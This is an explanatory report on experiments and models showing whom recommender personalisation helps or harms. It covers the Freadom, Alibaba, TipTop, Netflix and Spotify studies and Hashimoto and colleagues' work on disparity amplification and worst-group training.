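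Xie and colleagues use a different method to limit false discoveries when searching for characteristics, such as age or device, that predict the effect. Their software creates a fake "knockoff" of each characteristic, which has similar statistical relationships to the other characteristics but no information of its own about the effect. It keeps a real characteristic only if it predicts the effect clearly better than its knockoff does. It then estimates how many false discoveries to expect from the number of knockoffs that, by chance, predict better than the real characteristics.

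Meta's GEARS uses a language model to help engineers decide which version of a ranking system each group of users should get. It generates hundreds of policies from an experiment and rejects any that rely on groups whose membership changes too much. It also rejects a policy if the 95% confidence interval for its main gain includes zero. Yun and colleagues don't describe correcting for the number of policies searched, but a correction would probably have made little difference in their main example, because the gains were several times larger than their margins of error.

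In that example, the first version of the system raised one metric by 0.28% but lowered a second by 0.05%, and another version did roughly the reverse. Very active users benefited more from the first version, and less active users from the other. When GEARS assigned versions by group, the best policy raised the first metric by 0.35%. Meta counted the second metric as unchanged because its 0.03% fall wasn't statistically significant. But the margin of error was 0.06%, so the true fall could have been as large as 0.09%, more than the 0.05% fall that Meta was trying to avoid.

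### When nobody knows who belongs to a group

A company can't compare groups directly if it doesn't know who belongs to them, and users who disclose their age, gender or ethnicity may differ from those who don't. Rampisela and colleagues removed people with missing details from their data, so they didn't measure how well the recommenders served those people.

Asking everyone for this information puts users' privacy at risk. A list of their religions or ethnicities can leak, and the company that holds it may use it for other purposes, such as advertising. Even a table of averages can expose someone, because the average for a group of one is that person's own score. A minimum group size protects privacy and removes the least reliable estimates, but any loss in a group below the minimum then goes unreported.

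Estimating which group users belong to, as LinkedIn does, avoids having to ask them but makes losses harder to detect. Suppose only 70% of the users the software assigns to a group belong to it. If those users lost 1 point and the other 30% gained 0.3, the group's apparent loss would be 0.61 points. Detecting that would take about 2.7 times as many users as detecting the full 1-point loss.

Grouping people by taste or length of history requires no new personal details, but it relies on behavioural records, which can also reveal sensitive facts and are becoming harder to collect. Shi and colleagues report that privacy restrictions on mobile platforms have reduced the amount and quality of the data they can use to train Snap's models.

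Inequality between individuals can be measured without group labels, using the Atkinson index, for example. On all three datasets that Rampisela and colleagues used, the recommender with the lowest Gini coefficient across individuals also had the least inequality between demographic groups. But the order of the remaining recommenders wasn't always the same under the two kinds of measure.

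## Experiments that compared personalised with unpersonalised recommendations

Researchers can find out whom personalisation helps by giving a random group of users recommendations that ignore who they are, then comparing the effect on different kinds of people. They have done this with editors' choices on a children's reading app, popular products on Alibaba's shopping site and random posts on an Indian social media platform. Personalisation often made the biggest difference to people whose tastes were far from average.

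### Stories chosen for each child

Freadom is an app for children aged 3 to 12 in India who are learning to read English. It offers short illustrated stories, usually followed by a quiz. Editors used to choose the same stories for every child in a school grade. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2022) tested personalised selections in one section of the app, a row of 15 stories, and left the other sections unchanged.

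The researchers considered two ways of ranking the stories. The simpler one gives each child a number for how keenly they read and each story a number for its popularity, then adds the two. A child's number changes every story's score by the same amount, so the stories are in the same order for every child. Matrix factorisation adds a term for how well each story matches each child, so the order can differ between children. On past data, its predictions had a slightly lower average squared error (0.096 against 0.102), and the researchers chose it for the experiment.

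In the summer of 2021, 7,750 users were randomly assigned to either the editors' stories or the personal selections for two weeks. Matrix factorisation needs a long history of interactions, so the experiment included only users who had interacted with at least 60 stories, about 15% of the total. The results cover the roughly 3,000 who opened the app during those two weeks.

A story that the child finished scored 1 point, an unfinished one scored 0.5, and a look at the description scored 0.3. The average total for the section was 0.28 with the editors' stories and 0.45 with the personalised selections, a rise of 60%. Across the whole app, the average rose by 14%, from 3.79 to 4.32, but the margin of error was about as large as the rise.

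Agrawal and colleagues then compared children by taste. They counted a story as popular if it was among the quarter that users had finished most often before the experiment. They classed children as niche readers if they had chosen other stories more than half of the time, and as heavy users if they were in the more active half.

| Group | Change in section score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
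| All users | +0.17 | ±0.10 |
| Niche readers | +0.33 | ±0.17 |
| Other readers | +0.04 | ±0.12 |
| Heavy users, niche | +0.51 | ±0.26 |
| Heavy users, other | −0.02 | ±0.24 |

Nearly all of the average gain therefore came from niche readers. The effect on other readers was close to zero, and the margin of error includes a small loss.

One list for everyone serves niche readers worst. Suppose, for example, that editors choose ten stories for 100 children, of whom 70 like only animal stories, 15 like sport, 10 like space and 5 like folk tales. Replacing an animal story with a folk tale gains 5 readers and loses 70. Editors who want as much reading as possible will therefore choose ten animal stories, which gives 70 children ten stories they like and the other 30 none. With personal lists, all 100 can have ten stories they like, so only those 30 gain.

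Real editors mix their selections and most children like several kinds of story, so the contrast is usually smaller. But the app's records fit this explanation. Niche readers and other readers saw similarly popular stories under the editors' system, but niche readers saw less popular stories than other readers did when selections were personalised.

Niche readers made up 59% of the heavy users in the Freadom experiment, and the average effects imply that they were roughly two fifths of all users. Each preferred stories unlike the app's most popular ones, but there were enough of these readers to raise the average effect substantially.

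Some heavy users may have counted as niche only because they had already finished the popular stories. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since 573 heavy users still mostly read popular stories. Niche readers also gained more after the researchers adjusted for how much each child had read before. When software grouped users by their predicted benefit instead, the effects differed fairly little between groups, though the group with the highest predicted benefit contained more niche readers and heavy users.

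The personal selections also attracted children who hadn't opened any of the section's stories in the previous two weeks. Among these children, the score rose by 87%, although from a very low level. They could see the first few stories on the app's home page, so better choices there may have been enough to draw them in.

### Alibaba without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 555,800 randomly chosen Alibaba customers. For about half of them, the software that chose homepage recommendations could no longer use their demographic details or their past browsing and purchases, so it recommended products that were popular with everyone. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works, the number of different products it recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled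 90% of the places.

*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same experiment, which ran on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, to study what customers did when the recommendations got worse. The table shows how removing personal data changed average outcomes per customer. The last column adds the two channels together.

| Outcome | Homepage recommendations | Search | Both together |
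|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −33% | +7% | −13% |
| Clicks | −84% | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | −86% | +7% | −9% |
| Sales value | −81% | +6% | −5% |

The 81% fall is therefore in the value of sales made through homepage recommendations, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Summaries of the experiment have often been less precise. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) describes an 81% decline in purchases, which could easily suggest that customers almost stopped shopping. *Understanding Big Data* (Bolton, Holmström and colleagues, 2021), which reports on an earlier version of the study, gives the fall in transactions as 86% in one place and 81% in another.

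Customers' total spending fell much less because homepage recommendations accounted for only 13% of sales through the two channels, and extra purchases through search replaced about half of the lost value. If the errors in the two channels are independent, the 5% fall in total spending is within the margin of error, but the 9% fall in orders is well outside it.

The averages hide differences between customers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), USC Marshall's summary of the paper, reports that browsing and purchases fell most among newer customers, women and people in smaller cities and towns. CKGSB's summary adds that the change hurt people with low purchasing power. Neither summary gives the size of these differences or their margins of error, so this evidence is weaker than the averages or the results from the reading app.

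A drop in clothing recommendations may explain part of the result for women. Without personal data, customers' recommendations included 91% fewer clothes and more than four times as many furniture and grocery products, since almost anyone might buy a pillow or garbage bags. Yuan and colleagues note that women buy most women's clothing, which makes it a poor choice for a list that has to suit everyone.

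When customers' favourite kind of product nearly disappeared from the homepage, they viewed about 10% more products of that kind through search and typed longer, more specific queries. They didn't search more for missing products in which they had shown little interest.

The finding about newer customers seems to conflict with the reading app's results, where heavy users gained more from personalisation than light users (0.30 points against 0.09). Heavy users may have gained more partly because they already read more, so the same percentage gain adds more points. The reading experiment also left out anyone with a short history. On Alibaba, the software could use demographic details even for newer customers, so they still had personalisation to lose. Yuan and colleagues also found that experienced customers adapted better to the change, perhaps because they were more used to searching.

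The experiment was also too short to show whether customers would eventually stop looking at the homepage or shop elsewhere. Alibaba might have improved the unpersonalised list if it had planned to keep it.

### A feed of random posts

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more drastic change on "TipTop", a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Two million randomly chosen users got random posts instead of their personalised feed, while a comparison group of six million kept the usual system.

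Kalra wanted to know whether this would reduce engagement with hateful content, especially posts that attack or threaten India's Muslim minority. To identify these "toxic" posts, Kalra combined TipTop's label for political posts with scores from Perspective, Google software that estimates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion.

Over a month, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the comparison group. They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts on average, 212 instead of 247. If these last two figures describe the same users, they spent about a quarter less time on each post, probably because they skipped more of them. The drop in posts viewed would then understate how much less the random feed interested them.

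The effect on toxic posts depended on users' earlier exposure to them. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before viewed 38 in a month with a personalised feed and about 19 with a random feed. Users who had seen the fewest viewed 10 with a personalised feed and 13 with a random one. Random selection gives everyone roughly the average mix of posts, so the people whose usual mix was furthest from the average saw the largest changes.

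The most exposed users viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, the largest fall that Kalra reports. The fall across all users was 14%. Users with a strong interest in toxic posts were also more likely to leave TipTop. Unequal departures can distort a comparison between the users who remain, but Kalra calculated the range of effects consistent with these departures and found it narrow.

In the TipTop experiment, as on the reading app, people with uncommon tastes got much less of what they usually chose, and they used the service less. But few people would welcome more posts attacking Muslims in the same way as more folk tales. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether lower engagement is a loss to the user.

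### Whether lower engagement is a loss

The most exposed users showed by their choices that they preferred the personalised feed. In a survey of more than 8,000 people from the experiment, those most affected by the change reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra also found that users with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and concluded that people seek out posts that match their tastes. The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, so the random feed doesn't appear to have changed those tastes.

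Even so, it is unclear how much these users missed the toxic posts. If they normally viewed at least 247 posts a month, the average for everyone, a 23% fall would be at least 57 posts. They viewed only about 19 fewer toxic posts, so most of the posts they stopped viewing would not have been toxic. A random feed also changes how many religious or romantic posts people see, so these users may have cut back because they saw less of everything they liked.

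People may also choose things that aren't good for them. Someone who watches angry videos late into the night may wish they had gone to bed, but by the measure of a recommender designed to increase viewing time, the night was a success. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, sets out plans for an experiment on this problem on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If personalisation makes it harder for some people to stop, heavier use could be a sign of harm.

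Engagement figures also leave out the people the posts attack. A user who enjoys hateful posts may be worse off without them, while Muslims may be better off because fewer people see and share them. Users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total, although they were more likely to share each one they saw. The change could therefore be good overall and still have made the service worse for users who wanted those posts.

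The least exposed users saw three more toxic posts a month, which may have upset some of them. Each of those posts counts as one post viewed, just as a welcome post would.

Alibaba's results show that search engagement can rise because recommendations got worse. Customers viewed 7% more products through search after the homepage stopped showing what they wanted. Clicks and orders through search also rose, but many customers were doing extra work to find what the homepage used to show them, which search data alone would not reveal.

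The fall in orders is harder to interpret. Some customers probably missed a product they would have been glad to own, and others may have avoided an impulse purchase they would have regretted. Finding out which would require asking customers later or checking how many products they returned.

Finishing a story is probably closer to a real benefit, because children need practice to learn to read. But Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure learning. Their system favoured the stories a child was most likely to engage with, which aren't necessarily the ones that teach the most. They also didn't know what the children would otherwise have been doing. Twenty extra minutes on the app are worth more if they replace a video game than if they replace reading a book with a parent.

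*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, 2025) describes a test of more than a month on the mobile app of *Aftenposten*, a Norwegian newspaper. Personalisation raised engagement and made the app easier to navigate. Companies and researchers often treat higher engagement as a good predictor that users will stay, but Holzleitner notes that nobody had directly measured the effect of personalisation on how many readers leave, which would take much longer.

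A fall in one group's engagement is therefore good evidence that the recommendations fit that group's habits less well. Whether the group is worse off depends on what its members do instead and whether they would endorse their earlier habits. Niche readers who find fewer stories they want to finish are most likely worse off, but part of the fall among TipTop's most exposed users may not be a loss.

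### Why later upgrades are a separate question

The reading app provides the clearest evidence that personalisation can help people with unusual tastes more than anyone else. An unpersonalised list is built around common tastes, so people with other tastes get very little from it and have the most to gain. Alibaba's results are less direct evidence, because the customers whose browsing and purchases fell most were newer, female or from smaller places, which is a poor indication of how unusual their tastes were. The niche group that suffered disproportionately at Alibaba was merchants rather than customers.

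These experiments probably also make personalisation look better than it would against a stronger alternative. Random posts are an especially weak comparison because they leave out even the popular posts that many people would enjoy. Personalisation would have less room to improve on a carefully edited list with something for every major taste.

Once a service is personalised, people with unusual tastes already get some recommendations that suit them. An upgrade could help them by recognising rare interests more accurately, or hurt them by improving predictions for the majority at their expense. Longer training of a large news recommender had a similar effect, making it slightly worse for readers with little history.

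In this example, a service with 100 users first replaces a common list with personal recommendations, then upgrades the recommender. The figures are useful recommendations per user per week:

| System | 80 mainstream users | 20 niche users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list for everyone | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |
| First personalised system | 11 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Upgraded system | 12.5 | 7 | 11.4 |

Introducing personalisation gives each niche user five more useful recommendations and each mainstream user one more. The upgrade then raises the average again, but each niche user loses one useful recommendation.

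If the company tested the upgraded system against the common list, it would find that niche users had gained 4 and mainstream users 2.5. It could correctly report that personalisation helped niche users most, but it would miss the loss that the upgrade caused. To detect that loss, it would have to compare the upgraded system with the previous personalised one. Netflix made this kind of comparison in a test with 8.5 million subscribers.

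## Netflix's 8.5-million-subscriber test of better recommendations

From February to April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on an old version of its recommender while others received every improvement the company made. Both versions personalised their recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days.

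Netflix made twelve major changes during the test, most of them near the start. They included separate ranking models for particular rows of the homepage, new input data and different weights on the outcomes the models predict. The homepage's design stayed the same. Netflix had tested each change separately and kept it because it seemed to improve the service. It did not intend any of them to promote titles of a particular popularity.

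| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of plays coming from recommendations | +0.5% |

The last row counts only the first play of each session, to exclude people who continue to the next episode. All the figures are relative changes, so a share of 50% would rise to 50.25%. Someone who normally watches an hour a day would watch about 13 more minutes over the 60 days. The gains are small, but they held steady or grew from week to week.

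Aridor and colleagues also ranked titles by how often subscribers played them. Recommendations and viewing shifted from the top 5% of titles to the next 45%, and changed little for the bottom half. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The HHI is the sum of the titles' squared shares, so it is 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares and 1 if a single title has the entire share.

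The number of titles that subscribers watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter, rose by 1.3%, so the extra plays weren't all titles that people started and gave up on. Positive ratings rose by 0.57%. Both measures fell slightly as a share of all titles played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays included titles people were less keen on, since matches tend to get worse as a person plays more titles. Overall, subscribers found more to watch, of about the same average quality.

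### Why moderately popular titles gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. A title's value to a viewer is its general popularity plus the viewer's personal liking for it. The recommender knows the popularity but gets only a noisy signal of the personal liking. It multiplies this signal by a weight between 0 and 1, adds the popularity, and recommends the title with the highest score. The weight is

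w = δλσ²/(1 + δλσ²),

where δ is the quality of the technology, λ is the amount of data about the title, and σ² is how much personal liking varies. This is the same kind of shrinkage that analysts use to adjust noisy results for small groups. When data are scarce, the weight is close to 0 and the score is little more than the title's popularity, so the recommender falls back on hits.

For example, take two viewers who would each get a value of 2 from a current hit and 3 from their favourite title. One favourite is moderately popular (popularity 1, personal liking 2) and has a λ of 0.8. The other is a niche title (popularity 0, personal liking 3) with a λ of 0.1. If σ² is 1 and the signals happen to be accurate, the scores are:

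| Viewer's favourite | Score with δ = 1 | Score with δ = 2 | Score of the hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately popular | 1.89 | 2.23 | 2 |
| Niche | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2 |

Doubling the quality of the technology lifts the moderately popular title above the hit, so the first viewer now gets the right recommendation. The second viewer still gets the hit, and would until δ passed 20.

In the model, recommending a title makes it more appealing, and viewers play the title that appeals to them most, or play nothing. Some people who would have ignored the hit now watch something, while others switch from the hit to a title they like more. Total viewing and the share of plays from recommendations both rise.

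The effect on each kind of title also depends on how many viewers like it best. If 30% of viewers prefer a moderately popular title and 5% prefer a niche one, raising the chance of a correct match by ten percentage points correctly matches another 3% of all viewers with the moderately popular title, but only another 0.5% with the niche one.

In the model, niche viewers get a smaller share of the gain but lose nothing. These results come from assumptions. Aridor and colleagues assume that better technology never makes the recommender less likely to find a viewer's favourite, and that, at Netflix's current stage, moderately popular titles gain more than niche ones. The model therefore plausibly explains the results of the test, but it can't rule out hidden losses.

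The version of the model with noisy signals, in the appendix by Aridor and colleagues, allows some users to lose. When δ is close to 0, the recommender offers everyone the hit, which is the right choice for people who like the hit best. As it begins to use noisy signals, it will sometimes offer those people something else, so the users who lose would be those with the most common taste. Aridor and colleagues state that accuracy never falls for any kind of title, but this can't be true for hits when their accuracy starts at 100%.

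### Going back to older recommenders

A companion study, first released in 2025 and revised in June 2026, estimates what would happen if Netflix went back to simpler methods. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of what people choose to watch each day, using 35 days of data from about two million US users and 7,000 titles. It estimates each person's tastes from their viewing history and adds a bonus to titles that Netflix recommends. They then replaced the recommendations with simulated ones:

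| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration of viewing (HHI) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. Netflix used matrix factorisation about ten years earlier, but the researchers simulated a basic, untuned version, so a carefully built one might do better. But they also assumed that people would trust the worse recommendations as much as the current ones. If people trusted them less, engagement would fall further.

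Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model with an experiment that showed users more of some kinds of titles and less of others. The model's predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. By the model's estimate, the holdback's 0.21% rise in days with a play was about a twentieth of the total improvement over matrix factorisation.

Zielnicki and colleagues also found that moderately popular titles benefit most from being recommended to the right people, which fits the holdback results. But their model gives a recommended title the same bonus for every user, so it can't show whether some kinds of people respond less to recommendations. The published results also compare titles rather than groups of viewers.

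### Spotify's podcast experiment

Personalisation can increase engagement while narrowing what each person consumes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten podcasts. A neural network chose the podcasts for about half of the users, based on their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

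Personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of each person's listening was 11.5% lower. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when a person listens to only one category and 0.69 when their listening is split equally between two. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another.

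The result for variety depends on which users are counted. Average variety across all users rose by 21%, because people who stream nothing score zero and personalisation turned some of them into listeners. Of the users who got personalised recommendations, 6.5% streamed a podcast, compared with about 4.8% in the comparison group.

These new listeners accounted for the whole 29% increase in average streaming. Holtz and colleagues estimate that the small group who would have listened under either system streamed 0.082 fewer podcasts each with personalised recommendations, a fall of about 5% from the 1.6 podcasts streamed by the average listener in the comparison group.

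It is less clear that these people were worse off. Someone who immediately finds a good podcast has less reason to try others, and the row disappeared after a person's first stream. Nobody can observe who would have listened under both systems, so the researchers estimated this from age, gender and account age. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended.

The Netflix and Spotify results may be compatible. Netflix subscribers played more distinct titles, but Aridor and colleagues didn't measure the variety of genres each person watched, which could have narrowed as it did on Spotify. Consumption became less concentrated on the most popular items on both services. Narrower listening isn't always a loss, since someone who loves true crime may be happy listening only to that. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier research in which Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely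 to leave, but variety may not have been the reason they stayed.

### What happened to niche viewers

Aridor and colleagues report no results by type of subscriber or for cancellations. The shift away from hits gives some reason to think that people with less common tastes gained, as niche readers did when the children's reading app introduced personal selections. But title-level results can't establish this, because very different changes for individual viewers can add up to the same totals.

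In this example, 100 subscribers each play ten titles a month. Each entry gives the number of hits, moderately popular titles and niche titles, in that order:

| | Each of 80 mainstream viewers | Each of 20 niche viewers | All plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 8, 2, 0 | 2, 4, 4 | 680, 240, 80 |
| After, possibility A | 7, 3, 0 | 2, 4, 4 | 600, 320, 80 |
| After, possibility B | 7, 2, 1 | 2, 8, 0 | 600, 320, 80 |

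Both possibilities match the pattern at Netflix, where plays of hits fell, plays of moderately popular titles rose and plays of niche titles did not change. Nothing changes for niche viewers under possibility A. Under possibility B, they stop watching niche titles altogether, while mainstream viewers each watch one more niche title.

The rise in total viewing doesn't rule out a drop among a small group of subscribers either. If everyone initially watched the same amount and 2% of subscribers then watched 10% less, a 0.58% rise among the others would still produce the overall 0.37% gain.

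To check whether the average hides any losses for smaller groups, Netflix could group subscribers by language, length of history, or their viewing before the test, such as the share of their plays that came from outside the top 5% of titles. It could then compare the old and new systems within each group on hours viewed, days with a play, ratings and later cancellations.

The test was large enough to measure effects on small groups. If Netflix split the subscribers equally between the two systems, a group containing 2% of them would have about 86,000 people on each side. If about 95% of those people kept their subscriptions, the margin of error for the difference in retention between the two systems would be about 0.2 percentage points. A holdback can also reveal losses that build up gradually. If each of twelve updates reduced a group's viewing by 0.5%, each loss might be too small to notice,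 but together they would total about 6%.

Netflix already makes similar breakdowns elsewhere. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) describes an internal study of an unnamed treatment that improved retention on average. When members were divided into four segments, one benefited much more than the others, and another gained almost nothing from higher doses. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but it shows that Netflix has the tools to examine how effects differ between groups. The company's software for such studies displays results by segment by default.

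The holdback is evidence that subscribers weren't abandoning recommendations on average. If they had started to ignore the suggestions and search for titles instead, the share of plays from recommendations would probably have fallen. But this share can rise even if a small group stops using recommendations entirely. If the share started at 50% for everyone and 0.5% of subscribers stopped using recommendations, an increase to 50.5% among the rest would produce the 0.5% rise that Netflix measured. The figure also covers the whole homepage, so it is weak evidence about any single feature, such as the shuffle-play button that Netflix withdrew. And it leaves out subscribers who stop watching altogether, because they have no plays to count.

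## What happens to the average when badly served users leave

An average over active users leaves out everyone who has quit. In the example of 100 users, an update left 80 of them with 11.5 useful recommendations a week and 20 with 7, for a mean of 10.6. If ten of those 20 users leave, the mean rises to 11.0, even though the remaining 90 users get the same recommendations as before.

| Badly served users who leave | Total useful recommendations | Mean among those remaining | Mean over the original 100 |
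|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,060 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 990 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 920 | 11.5 | 9.2 |

The last column counts each person who left as zero. Once ten people have left, the value in that column is below 10, which is what everyone had before the update. An A/B test that keeps counting everyone it enrolled can therefore show harm that is missing from a report on active users. If all 20 leave, even comparing the two groups of active users won't show the harm, because only one group remains.

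A drop in the number of users would normally reveal the departures, but new users can offset it. If ten new mainstream users replace the ten who left, the service has 100 users again and a mean of 11.05.

Departures have shrunk the badly served group from 20% of users to 11%, so the multiplier (1 − w)/w has risen from 4 to 8. The next update can now raise the average even if each remaining member of the group loses almost eight times what each other user gains.

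### A loop of errors, departures and retraining

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They had in mind services such as speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with minority accents, but the model applies to any system that learns from its users. Each round has four steps:

1. The system serves everyone, and group k has an average error of R.
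2. A fraction ν(R) of the group stays. This is the retention function, and it falls as the error rises.
3. A fixed number of newcomers, b, joins the group.
4. The system retrains on its current users to minimise their average error.

A group with λ users in one round has λ × ν(R) + b in the next, where ν(R) is the share of users who stay when the error is R, and b is the number of newcomers. If the error stays constant, the group's size settles at b/(1 − ν(R)). Suppose the share of users who leave equals the error rate and 1,000 newcomers join each round. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. Retraining then gives the larger group more weight, which can widen the difference in errors and so the difference in size. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

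In one simulation, two groups each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 newcomers per round. The system had to sort points into two classes by drawing a straight line between them. One line worked well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was no better than chance for the other.

The system began with the line that suited both groups. Chance differences in accuracy then left one group slightly smaller, and retraining began to favour the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group.

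The group had shrunk to almost nothing as a share of all users, but 1,000 new members still joined it every round. At a 50% error rate, it would level off at 2,000 people, while a group with almost no errors would keep growing by nearly 1,000 a round. How long this would take in practice depends on the length of a round. If people decided once a month whether to stay, 500 rounds would take more than 41 years. If they decided daily, it would take about 16 months.

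### When equal groups become unstable

Two groups can start with the same size and the same error and still drift apart. For k such groups, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that equality is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν)/|ν′|.

Here 1 − ν is the share of users who leave each round, and |ν′| is how steeply retention falls as the error rises. The term ρ measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users shifts error from one group to another when the system retrains. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of GH⁻¹Gᵀ, where G contains the slope of each group's error with respect to the model's parameters and H is the curvature of the average error. The result applies when the error function is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point.

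The paper's simplest example is a system that must give everyone the same number. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and each user's error is the squared distance between the system's number and their group's right answer. If the groups are the same size, the best compromise is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. If retention is e^(−R), ρ is 4, which is greater than the right-hand side of about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

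Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 users, of whom 368 stay each round and 632 newcomers replace the rest. If chance makes the groups 1,010 and 990, the system's answer moves slightly towards the larger group. That group's members then stay a little more often, and the next round has about 1,011 and 989. The difference grows by about 10% a round at first, and eventually the system gives nearly everyone the larger group's answer.

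But the spiral isn't inevitable. The same imbalance would shrink if retention at that point were 15% less sensitive to error, or if the groups' needs conflicted less, as they would with a flexible model that can give each group its own answer.

Some ways of measuring error remove this safety margin. If the system minimises the plain distance instead of the squared distance, its best answer is the median, which jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as that group has one more member than the other. An equal split between the groups is then unstable whenever retention falls as error rises.

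### Protecting a group that nobody has identified

Worst-group training, as described earlier, needs to know who belongs to each group. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a version that needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group worth protecting, α. It considers every way of giving some examples more weight and others less, within a limit, and minimises the highest average error that any of these could produce:

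minimise over models: the maximum of the average of vℓ.

Here ℓ is the error on an example and v is the factor by which its weight changes. The factors must average 1, and the average of (v − 1)² must not exceed r = (1/α − 1)². For a group of 20% (α = 0.2), r is 16. This limit allows all the weight to go to any group of at least that size, so no such group can have a higher average error than the maximum weighted average. Reducing that maximum therefore protects the group without anyone needing to know who is in it.

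Searching through all possible weights would be slow, but the problem has an equivalent "dual" form that is easier to solve:

minimise over η: C × √(average of [ℓ − η]₊²) + η.

The notation [ℓ − η]₊ means the amount by which an error exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The paper gives C as √(2r + 1). With the limit defined as above, the exact constant is √(r + 1), but the paper's larger value still gives a valid upper bound.

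An engineer can treat η as a setting and train the model to minimise the average of [ℓ − η]₊². Errors below η add nothing to this average, and errors above it add the square of the excess, so large errors count much more than small ones. In the earlier example, one model has an error of 2 for 90% of users and 5 for the other 10%, while the other model has errors of 2.4 and 3. If η is 2, the first model scores 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.244. Minimising the average therefore favours the second model, as training with known groups did.

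In the two-cluster simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test with unequal groups, accuracy for the minority group stayed at about 75% even when that group made up 1% of the data.

Without labels, though, the method can't distinguish a badly served minority from bad data. People who click at random and fake accounts will always have high errors, so the method will give them more weight. It can also protect the wrong people if a well-served group includes a few members with very large errors.

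Researchers have since adapted the idea to recommenders. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses conditional value at risk, which is the average error for a chosen share of users, those served worst. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete group data, notes that improving the worst case doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups. In *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues objected that label-free methods had brought no evident gain for users as a whole. In later tests by Wen and colleagues and by Acharya and colleagues, the average improved on some datasets.

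### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of African-American English between 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. For each mix they trained one model to minimise average error and another with their worst-case method.

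They hired 1,000 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 50 to each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets by clicking on an on-screen keyboard while the system offered suggestions. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

The researchers fitted curves to these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mix of dialects. They then simulated the loop, because a live experiment over many rounds would have cost too much. For African-American English, retention was 85% and median satisfaction 4.0 with the worst-case method, compared with 70% and 3.7 under ordinary training. For Standard American English, the worst-case method slightly lowered both.

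That difference in retention would compound. If each group gains 1,000 newcomers a round, one with 70% retention settles at about 3,300 users and one with 85% retention at about 6,700.

The study measured only survey answers and simulated the changes in group size over time. Nobody in it left a service or came back to one, and "retention" is the share of people who said yes to a question about future use. The dialect groups are groups of tweets, since the researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they spoke. The satisfaction rating came from asking workers how happy they were with the whole task, which included a lot of tedious clicking.

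Unexpectedly, satisfaction and retention under the worst-case method were higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words. A model's error is therefore only a rough guide to whether people stay.

### Fairness rules that can feed the spiral

A company's attempt to prevent the spiral by requiring equal treatment of groups at every update can backfire, as Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They studied systems that make a yes-or-no decision about each person by comparing a score with a threshold. People then stay or leave much as they do in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues.

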